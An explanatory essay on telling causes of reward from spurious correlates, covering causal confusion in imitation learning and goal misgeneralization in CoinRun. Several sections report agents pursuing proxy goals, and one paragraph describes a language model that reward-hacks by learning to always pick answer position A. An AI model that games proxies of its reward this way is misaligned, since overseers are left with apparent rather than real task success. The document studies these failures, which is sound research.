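# Telling a Shift in the Causes of Reward from a Shift in Its Spurious Correlates

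## What it means for a feature to cause reward rather than predict it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The policy depends on the situations in which the agent trained. Distribution shift occurs when the situations it meets afterwards follow a different probability distribution, and it is a common reason why an agent that did well in training does badly later.

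How much damage a shift does often depends on which features cause reward. Of the features that correlate with reward in training, a few help produce it and the rest only accompany it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of causal methods for reinforcement learning, gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to associate a blue sky with safe acceleration. The car fails in overcast Seattle, although the causes of safe driving (road geometry, vehicle dynamics and traffic rules) are unchanged.

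### Parents and interventions

A structural causal model is the usual way to define "cause" precisely. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which every variable has its own equation, x := f(parents of x, noise). The parents are the variable's direct causes, and the noise represents everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment, so the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and the equation cannot be reversed. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, which must contain no loops.

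Reward fits into this scheme like any other variable. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write it as a function of the state, the action and possibly some hidden factors. Most of what a state contains is not an input to that function, and the parts that are inputs are the causal parents of reward. A button press that makes the agent jump onto a coin also causes reward, but only through the coin, so it is not a parent.

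A spurious correlate is a feature that predicts reward in training without being one of these parents. Typically, the feature and the reward share a common cause. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. A high price then predicts a bad outcome even if the two treatments work equally well, because illness affects both the price and the outcome.

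Distinguishing a feature that causes reward from one that only predicts it requires the idea of an intervention. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to show how this differs from observation. A low barometer reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change the pressure. In probability terms, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, P(variable | parents). An intervention deletes the factor of the variable it sets and keeps the others. The assumption that the others stay the same is called the principle of independent mechanisms, and most reasoning about causes and shifts relies on it.

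### A thousand episodes with a coin and a wall

In a platform game, the agent runs to the right, and a coin lies against the wall at the end of the level. The developers log 1,000 training episodes. In 600, the agent touched the coin, reached the wall and got a reward of 10. In the other 400, it did neither and got 0. The game's code gives 10 for the coin and nothing for the wall, but a learner has access only to the log.

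"Reward is 10 if coin" fits the log with zero error. So does "reward is 10 if wall". Two yes-or-no features make four combinations, training showed two of them, and a rule can put anything it likes in the other two:

| Coin touched | Wall reached | Training episodes | "10 if coin" | "10 if wall" | "10 if both" | "10 if either" | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 600 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
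| no | no | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Any weighted average of the coin rule and the wall rule also fits. A million more episodes of the same sort would not rule out any of these candidates, and a preference for simple rules would not favor the coin rule or the wall rule, since they are equally simple. The rule a learner ends up with depends on properties of the learner, such as which object its network detects more easily.

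Interventions can separate the coin, which causes reward, from the wall, which only predicts it. Suppose the agent reaches the end of the level in 60% of episodes, and touches both the coin and the wall only when it does. In the log, episodes with either feature average a reward of 10, and episodes without it average 0. If we place a coin on the agent in every episode, do(coin = yes), the reward is always 10. If we remove the coin from every level, do(coin = no), it is always 0. If we instead place a wall against the agent in every episode, do(wall = yes), the average reward is 6, because the agent still touches the coin in 60% of episodes and the wall adds nothing. Removing the wall, do(wall = no), also gives an average of 6. The gap of 10 seen in the log therefore persists under intervention for the coin but disappears for the wall.

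Two such tests are enough to identify the cause, which a million passive episodes could not do. An episode with the coin but no wall yields 10, which eliminates "wall" and "both". An episode with the wall but no coin yields 0, which eliminates "either". This assumes that the reward has no noise and that the list of features is complete. A third feature, such as music that starts at the end of the level, would double the number of combinations. A learner can't always intervene, so some methods instead compare several environments and look for relations that hold in all of them.

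The same gap in the evidence appears when the learner is an agent choosing actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. They call a maze layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such layouts gives no signal against the proxy. On a distinguishing layout, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a set margin.

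A few exceptions in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, realistically, that training finds a policy only within some tolerance ε of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing layouts in training is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere falls within that tolerance. Once distinguishing layouts make up a share β of what the agent meets, that policy loses more than β times the margin. The theorem establishes that this can happen, but not how often it does. The coin game makes it easy to believe, though. If one episode in a thousand is exceptional, an agent that always chose the wall over the coin would lose 10 points in that episode, an average of 0.01 per episode.

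### Four shifts and three things they can break

The coin and the wall separate only if their joint distribution changes. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, treat any such change as the replacement of one or more mechanisms P(variable | parents), with the rest left as they were. For reward, it is useful to distinguish four cases.

**The values of the parents change.** The enemies get harder, and the agent reaches the end in 200 of 1,000 episodes instead of 600. Coin and wall still go together, so only the counts in the table's two familiar rows change, and every rule in the table still makes no errors. Budhathoki and colleagues measure a shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which splits into one contribution per mechanism. This shift is about 0.33 nats, all of it from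 the agent's chance of reaching the end, so even a sizeable shift can fail to reveal that a rule is wrong.

**Only the correlates change.** Suppose someone repaints every end wall from grey to green. The agent touches the coin as often as before, and touching it still gives a reward of 10. A predictor that identifies success by a patch of grey misclassifies all 600 successes, while one that detects the coin is unaffected. The grey sky over Seattle is another example of this kind of shift.

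**Decoupling** breaks the link between parents and correlates. Suppose the designers scatter the coins so that touching one is independent of reaching the wall, and each still happens in 60% of episodes. Of 1,000 episodes, 360 then have both, 240 the coin only, 240 the wall only and 160 neither. The wall rule is wrong in the 480 episodes that have only one of the two. Checking each feature separately would not reveal the change, because each still occurs in 60% of episodes, as in training. Repainting and decoupling can both come from a change in the mechanism that produces the correlate, but repainting introduces an unfamiliar value, whereas decoupling combines familiar values in unfamiliar ways.

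**The reward mechanism changes.** For example, the coin now gives a reward of −10, or of 1. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current definition of this shift. It splits one step of interaction into five components: the initial state, how a state produces an observation, how the hardware and software carry out the policy, the transition to the next state, and the reward given the state, action and next state. A reward-mechanism shift changes the last component, so the same state, action and next state bring a different reward.

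This definition excludes much of what people might loosely call "a change in the reward". Wibowo and colleagues count any layout that stays fixed from the start of an episode as part of the initial state, so a moved coin is an initial-state shift and leaves the reward mechanism unchanged. A repainted wall is also an initial-state shift, so their taxonomy, though useful for the reward mechanism, does not distinguish parents from correlates. They also exclude changes that arise purely because the agent has learned. If an agent improves from 600 successes to 900, that is not a shift in their sense, although a predictor fitted to the earlier episodes now receives a different mix of inputs.

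Their own experiment shows how a change in the reward mechanism alone can affect performance. Agents learned to cross a 30-by-30 grid to a target. At episode 250 of 400, the reward for a move changed from −0.0001 to −0.1, for an obstacle from −10 to −1, and for the target from +10 to +1. The total penalty for a 30-move walk therefore rose from 0.003 to 3, while the reward for reaching the target fell from 10 to 1. The target stayed in the same place, but all three learning algorithms reached it less often than in runs without the change. For one of them, DQN, the mean success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.594, compared with 0.687 without the change. Since the first 250 episodes were identical, this implies a drop of roughly 25 percentage points over the last 150, in agents that were still learning.

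Changes of this kind are not always harmful. The documentation of highway-env, a driving simulator from Farama, relies on the fact that scaling or shifting all rewards leaves the best policy as it was. (Even that has a limit, which the same documentation acknowledges: with negative rewards, an agent may do better to crash early and end the episode.)

To judge the damage from any of the four shifts, we have to distinguish the reward function, the reward model and the policy. The reward function is the rule that issues the reward, here a line of code. A reward model is a function that predicts reward and is learned from data, such as human comparisons of two outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also distinguishes learned rewards from those that people specify by hand. The policy is what the agent does.

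| Shift | In the coin game | Reward function | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the parents | 200 successes, formerly 600 | Still valid | At risk only for values absent from training, such as two coins in a level | At risk if the harder levels demand skills it lacks |
| Correlates alone | Every end wall repainted | Still valid | At risk if it relies on the wall | At risk if it steers by the wall |
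| Decoupling | Coins scattered through the level | Still valid | Wrong in the new combinations if it relies on the wall | May run capably to the wall and miss the coin |
| Reward mechanism | The coin costs 10 points | Out of date | Wrong even if it relies only on the coin | May go on collecting what now costs points |

It is much harder to work backwards from a drop in performance to the row of the table. Budhathoki and colleagues can attribute a change to its mechanisms because they start from a known causal graph. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source to future research, and give an example of the difficulty. At first an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera is accurate. Later it begins only 30% of them there, and the camera swaps left and right. Two components have changed, yet "left" still appears with probability 0.7, so the agent cannot detect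 either change from its observations until it moves.

### Parents in the code and parents the code omits

When a reward is hand-coded, the programmer can read its causal parents from the code. The coin game is a simplified version of CoinRun. In CoinRun, the only reward comes from the single coin at the end of the level, according to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. Researchers who later moved the coin found agents that ran to the end of the level without it. In highway-env, the reward is computed from the car's speed and whether it has collided, and in the parking task also from a goal position.

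The agent normally has no access to the structure of its reward function. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone must program every artificial reward function, yet the agent gets it as a black box that returns only a number. In the paper's example, an agent in an office earns a reward of 1 if it delivers coffee without breaking any decorations. Anyone who reads the specification can see three causes of reward: arrival at the office, the state of the decorations, and whether the agent picked up coffee earlier. If no training route passes near a decoration, the agent cannot learn from experience that the decorations matter. The paper proposes showing the agent the code, mainly so that it learns faster.

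The reward function's code identifies only the causes of the computed reward, and what the designer cares about may have other causes too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) models a designer who values L attributes of the world but whose reward function refers to only J of them, where J < L. It gives conditions under which endlessly optimizing such an incomplete reward drives the designer's overall utility arbitrarily low.

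This limits what "still valid" means in the table. Suppose the designer of the coin game wanted agents that finish levels, and chose the coin as a convenient marker. Then the wall is a causal parent of what she wants, and the coin is only a correlate. When the coins are scattered, an agent that runs to the wall does what she hoped for, but the reward function still rewards reaching the coin. The log of 1,000 episodes is the same whether she wanted agents to finish levels or to collect coins.

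*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as high performance on a proxy reward but poor performance on the true one, and goal misgeneralization as pursuing goals that conflict with those the training objective encodes. The language-model experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) fits the description of goal misgeneralization. The correct answer to every multiple-choice training question is option A, so the reward for choosing A is always right, but the model learns to pursue the answer's position.

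## The brake light and imitators that copy an effect of the expert's action

An agent can also learn a task without reward, by copying an expert. In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the data are demonstrations that record an observation Xᵗ, such as a camera image, and the expert's action Aᵗ at each moment t. A network learns to predict the action from the observation, and the trained network is the agent's policy. Because the data contain no reward, the causes and spurious correlates that matter are those of the expert's action.

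The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks of the same design learn to drive from pictures of the driver's view. The first gets the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, while the second gets the picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A policy that gets worse when given extra information is the telltale sign of this problem, which de Haan and colleagues called causal misidentification and most later papers call causal confusion.

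The brake light predicts braking because each stretch of braking lasts for many frames. Suppose a log has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for ten pedestrians, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" then fails only in the first frame of each stretch, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. A network that brakes in response to pedestrians but gets 3% of frames wrong scores lower. Yet a car driven by the light rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

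De Haan and colleagues draw the structure as a causal graph. The previous observation and action, Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], have arrows into every part of the present observation. Only some parts of that observation, such as the pedestrian, have an arrow into the expert's action. The brake light has no such arrow, but it still correlates with braking through the past, because a pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, which lit the light, and the same pedestrian is still in the road. Setting the light by hand, do(light = on), would not make the driver brake.

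When the imitator takes over, its own actions replace the expert's in Z, and the distribution of observations shifts. De Haan and colleagues model any such shift as an intervention on X. They prove that a learner can match the expert's response to every intervention, P(A | do(X)), only if it has the right arrows into A. (The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the graph.)

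### Low error on held-out data, low reward in use

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in five control tasks. The tasks were MountainCar (a weak car must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was one more number in the state, at a position unknown to the learner. In the Atari games, it was a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies had the same network design and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the Atari games, a screen without the symbol.

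All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies that didn't receive the previous action as input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had a lower validation loss than the policy without it but earned less reward.

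These correlates were planted, but de Haan and colleagues also point to a natural case, in a table from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. Networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Their input was the front view plus an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians, and some versions of the plan also showed the car's own recent positions. In the table, "perplexity" is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions on held-out data, so lower is better. "Distance" is the average distance between interventions, when the game took over from a stuck car.

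| Overhead plan | History of own positions | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the two rows in which the plan turns with the car. If the logarithms are natural, history raised the typical probability that the network gave to the expert's actual choice from about 37% to 43%, while the distance between interventions fell by nearly half. The north-up plans show the same pattern. The fit to held-out data improved, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, although Wang and colleagues blame behavioral cloning for overfitting to the expert's data.

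Held-out data cannot reveal the fault because the same expert produced them. In a new log of the expert's driving, the light still follows the brake and braking still lasts 20 frames, so the light rule again scores 98%. Validation estimates the error in situations that the expert's actions lead to. However precise that estimate is, it does not measure how well the imitator will perform on the road, where its own actions affect which situations it meets.

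Statistics alone can't identify the causes here either. In the MountainCar data, the two true causes have mutual information of 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the expert's action. The added previous action has 0.654 bits, which is higher than the value for one of the true causes. A standard causal discovery algorithm would check whether each variable still carries information about the action once Z is known. All three values drop below 0.03 bits, and the highest, 0.027, belongs to the previous action, so the algorithm would find no cause of the expert's action in the state. The test relies on the faithfulness assumption, which fails here because MountainCar's physics is deterministic and the previous state and action fix the present state.

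### One policy for every set of causes

De Haan and colleagues therefore intervene. If the observation has n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. That is 8 for MountainCar, which has three variables, and over a billion for Pong, which has 30. Training a separate policy for each graph is infeasible, so they train one network to cover them all. Each graph is a list G of n ones and zeros, where a one marks a variable as a cause. At each training step, the method draws G at random, multiplies the observation by G to blank out the variables marked zero, and feeds the network the masked observation and G. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables. After training, fixing G gives the policy π_G, which uses only the variables that G marks as causes.

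A policy that uses the brake light fits the demonstrations about as well as one that uses the pedestrian, so this stage doesn't determine which policy to choose. That choice depends on one of two kinds of test.

In the first, an expert answers questions. The method runs the mixture of policies to collect states, and scores each state by how much the policies disagree there:

D(X) = E_G [ KL( π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X) ) ]

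Here π_mix is the average over all graphs, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. Suppose there are only two policies, one that follows the light and one that follows the pedestrian, each 99% sure of its choice. When the light is on and the road is empty, the first brakes with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. The mixture gives 0.5, and D is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two policies. When the light is on and a pedestrian is in the road, the policies agree and D is zero. One expert answer about the first state is enough to choose between the policies, but an answer about the second wouldn't help. The method therefore sends the states with the highest D to the expert and favors the graphs whose policies best match the answers. D could also be used to flag unfamiliar inputs.

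The alternative is policy execution, which needs no expert. The method picks a graph G, lets π_G act for one episode, and records the total reward R_G. It treats the graph's likelihood as proportional to exp(R_G). A policy that relies on the brake light crashes, and its graph becomes less likely. This goes beyond pure imitation because it uses the environment's reward function to compare policies, although it needs only one total per episode.

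Neither test could try a billion graphs one by one, so De Haan and colleagues assume that a graph's score is a sum of separate contributions, E(G) = ⟨w, G⟩ + b, with one weight per variable. After each episode, the method updates the weights by linear regression on all the graph and reward pairs so far, then draws the next graph with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩. For Pong, 30 weights and a constant replace a billion separate scores. The sum can't represent a variable whose contribution depends on which others are present, as velocity's would if it helped only in combination with position. De Haan and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the method returns only the most probable graph at the end.

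A single pixel in an image is neither a cause nor a correlate, so an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, first turns each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Its training encourages each number to track one independent factor, but such disentangled variables are hard to obtain in general.

### Tens of episodes, and where the method fell short

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by policy execution found the correct set of causes, and after tens of episodes its reward came close to that of policies without the planted correlate. In all three Atari games it clearly beat the confused policies, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched policies that never had the symbol on the screen. De Haan and colleagues also took the variables that the Pong search had discarded as non-causes, replaced them with random values, and redrew the frame. The digit changed or became unreadable,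 while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

Expert queries did less well. They closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, using far fewer queries than DAgger, but were ineffective on the Atari games. DAgger is the best-known interactive method, in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. This seems plausible, because a policy can disagree with the expert in many frames without losing reward, or miss the ball by disagreeing only in the frame where it arrives.

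In another test, a fixed random rotation entangled the variables in MountainCar's three-number state. Each number became a blend of the true causes and the previous action, so no mask could remove the correlate cleanly.

| Kind of test | Separate variables | Entangled variables |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries, 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

MountainCar deducts a point per time step, so entanglement added 8 steps with policy execution and 25 with expert queries. De Haan and colleagues call these results significantly lower, but their table gives no error bars, and 8 points is small for a task where other researchers report a spread of about 16. The 25-point drop with expert queries is more convincing.

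### Confusion about causes, or feedback?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes that the problem is causal. It argues that these failures are ordinary covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs), which feedback makes worse. The imitator's action becomes part of its next input. If it brakes once by mistake, its next input lists "brake" as the previous action, so it predicts "brake" again and the car stays stuck.

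In the strict sense, X and A are confounded only if P(A | do(X)) differs from P(A | X), which typically requires an unrecorded common cause. Spencer and colleagues object that the benchmarks of de Haan and colleagues have no such cause, since Z is fully observed. With unlimited data covering every state, plain cloning would converge on the expert's policy even with the previous action among its inputs. They attribute the failures to limited data or to a policy class too narrow to contain the expert's policy.

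The driving log contains 20 frames in which the brake light and the presence of a pedestrian don't match. In principle, those frames are enough to refute the light rule, whereas the coin log had no such episodes. But they are only 20 frames in 1,000, so if 98% accuracy is good enough, a learner may keep the wrong rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar result for reinforcement learning when the distinguishing layouts are rare.

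Feedback then compounds the cloned policy's errors, because an early mistake leads to states missing from the expert's demonstrations. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an error at every step, whereas without compounding we would expect one error in the whole run.

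What to do about it depends, for Spencer and colleagues, on how far the demonstrations reach:

- If the class of policies can represent the expert exactly, they prescribe more data and a broad enough network.
- If it cannot, but the expert visits every state now and then, a simulator is enough. Their method, ALICE, runs the imitator in the simulator to see which states it reaches, and gives the demonstrations from those states more weight. The excess cost then grows with Tε instead of T²ε.
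- If the expert never visits some states that the imitator reaches, an interactive method such as DAgger is unavoidable.

They also reran common benchmarks with careful optimization and 25 expert trajectories. On MountainCar, adding the previous action did no harm (−105.4, compared with −107.8 without it). Adding it lowered reward from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and from 3,353 to 2,920 on a four-legged robot, but the spreads were so large that neither drop means much by itself. So adding the previous action is less dangerous than the 2019 experiments suggest, at least in easy tasks with plenty of data, but these results don't show that it is harmless.

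Some of the best evidence for the feedback account is in the 2019 paper. De Haan and colleagues also tried GAIL, which trains a policy on its own runs until a second network can no longer distinguish them from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL's learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. DAgger also recovered good reward with the correlate present, after hundreds of queries to the expert on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Both methods train on the states that the imitator reaches, and neither uses a causal graph. The causal search was more efficient, needing tens of episodes on Hopper where GAIL needed about 1,500.

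The causal account recommends removing the misleading feature, but later work shows that this can be difficult. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) treats the "copycat problem", in which a policy repeats its own last action, as a kind of causal confusion. It notes that a policy with a history of observations can do worse than one with only the latest. The history reveals the previous action even when that action is not an input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) warns against removing all information about the previous action, because much of it is shared with the correct next action. Its method uses adversarial training to remove only the information that the two actions do not share. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, the policy copied its last velocity command. When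 the researchers withheld the command, the policy used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of human gaze to steer a network toward the relevant parts of the image, but states that this does not address copying over time.

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning fails even with infinite data if a common cause really is hidden. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise separates hidden confounders from the observed nuisances that de Haan and colleagues study, and calls the two problems orthogonal.

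*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests the hidden case with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where there is a wind that the robot cannot sense. The expert knows which way its body faces, while the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In training, the compass predicts the expert's turns, but this relation no longer holds when the wind changes.

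Plain cloning and three other standard methods then succeeded in 0% of runs in a medium and a large maze. A version of cloning that ignored the compass reached 77.9% in the medium maze, where the expert reached 87.6%. In the large maze it reached 39.8% to the expert's 55.9%, because small errors accumulated on the longer route. A method that ignored the compass and also learned from its own runs reached 58.9%. Each account explains part of the failure, and Tagor and colleagues call causal adjustment necessary but not sufficient.

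Methods with and without the compass had earned nearly the same returns during training, under the original wind, so even running the imitator would not have exposed the fault unless someone changed the wind. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of the causal approach, because the causal versions also received a short window of recent steps, which helped on its own. They also require someone to know the causal diagram beforehand, and de Haan and colleagues had set out to automate the task of supplying one.

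### A robot that needed its distractors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the mask search to robot arms. They start with ACT, a transformer network that predicts the next 100 movements from a camera image. In simulation, the right arm of a two-armed robot picks up a red cube and passes it to the left. During training, six other cubes lie on the table, always in the same places and colors. Chen and colleagues remove these six cubes for the test.

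The paper's version, Causal-ACT, masks image features at random during training, then searches for the best mask using 50 episodes of policy execution. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, with 50 test episodes each.

| Policy | Distractors present | Distractors removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | not reported | 0.48 |
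| ACT trained with one to six distractors, all numbers equally likely | not reported | 0.91 |

ACT still touched the cube in 87% of test episodes and lifted it in 54%, so most of its failures came after it had reached the cube. The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's result without distractors as 0.88, but its table lists 0.88 as the rate of touching the cube and 0.82 as the rate of complete transfers.

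A random mask alone raised success from 0.23 to 0.48, so a good part of the gain comes from training with random masks, which works like dropout, a common way to keep a network from relying on any single input. The search accounts for the rest, but it is hard to see how 50 episodes could be enough, because the mask has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 entries, far more than 50 rewards can determine. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the distractors were on the table during those episodes. If they were, the rewards would hardly have penalized a policy for relying on them, and if they weren't, the mask was chosen under the test conditions.

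Unlike de Haan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that the variables need not be disentangled. They prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even if the parts of the observation influence one another, but not that a mask can separate the causes when one feature responds to both the red cube and a distractor. The same kind of mixing was the difficulty in the rotated MountainCar.

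Feedback explains little of ACT's initial failure, because the experimenters, not the robot's actions, removed the distractor cubes. The distractors also weren't correlates like the brake light, since they never changed during training and a constant predicts nothing by itself. ACT may have used them as landmarks to locate the red cube and the arms, or removing them may have produced images unlike any it had seen, as repainting the wall would in the coin game. Varying the number of distractors during training worked slightly better than the causal search, scoring 0.91, but it required new demonstrations and a designer who knew what would change. It scored only 0.34 when nearly all the randomized scenes contained six cubes.

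## The moved coin and agents that pursue a correlate of reward

Spencer and colleagues trace imitators' failures to states that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. Reinforcement learning avoids that gap because the agent trains and receives reward in the states its own actions lead to. The agent can still learn to pursue a correlate of reward if no state it reaches in training separates the correlate from the cause.

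The best-known demonstration uses the platform game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers decoupled the coin from the end of the level by putting it at a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

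Counting coins understates the failure, because a coin often lies in the path of an agent that isn't looking for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about an agent called ACE, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would hit the coin by accident by treating the coin as invisible. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so it had learned a little about coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with another learning algorithm, V-MPO. Their agent showed hardly any sign of having learned about coins, since it earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

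### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also earn little reward, but it would have lost a skill. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for agents that earn little in the test and still act as if they had a goal. To make this precise, they adapt a formalism called agents and devices, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

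p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if an agent was pursuing a reward function R, averaged over all candidate reward functions. p_dev is the trajectory's probability under a device d, a fixed rule that turns observations into moves, averaged over all such rules. The averages are weighted by prior probabilities η. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt is greater than p_dev.

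Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was equally likely to be the agent's goal, and the agent could make random moves at an unknown rate. A device reacted only to the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). The table gives the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a smaller number means a more likely path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
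|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start, until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies all four correctly, but the researchers generated these paths by rule to be clear examples of each type, so the check provides little evidence about trained networks. They report no such calculation for CoinRun, where they rely on watching the agent and claim only that "move right" is a plausible description of what it pursues. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in large environments.

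Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the test, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Suppose the coin is moved to a ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it has never practiced, and the agent runs past it to the wall. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a failure of capability under the stricter one. The stricter definition seems to describe the case better, since an agent that pursued the coin would have missed it too.

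### The critic stops at the wall and the actor goes through it

Langosco and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO, which uses an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward still to come, and training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. The actor and critic share a convolutional network that processes the image, and each has its own layers on top. The critic is the closest thing in CoinRun to a learned prediction of reward, though it is not a reward model, because it predicts future reward under the current policy.

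To find out what the critic responds to, Langosco and colleagues collected its outputs for 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, even though adding or removing it changes the available reward. This comparison comes close to an intervention on the coin. They also mapped which pixels most affected the value, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps with caution because the maps alone don't rule out that the coin matters somewhat.

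If the actor had learned the same thing, it would stop at the wall. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, at around step 35, and the agent kept going as the estimate fell. So the reward function depends on the coin, the critic's estimate depends on the wall, and the actor goes right.

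Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic, but don't test a more specific explanation. One plausible explanation is that the two have different tasks. The critic has to estimate how much reward is still to come, and seeing the end wall is strong evidence that the dangers are over and 10 points are near. In training, the coin adds nothing to that evidence. The actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right is nearly always a good choice, including in the long stretches where the wall is out of view.

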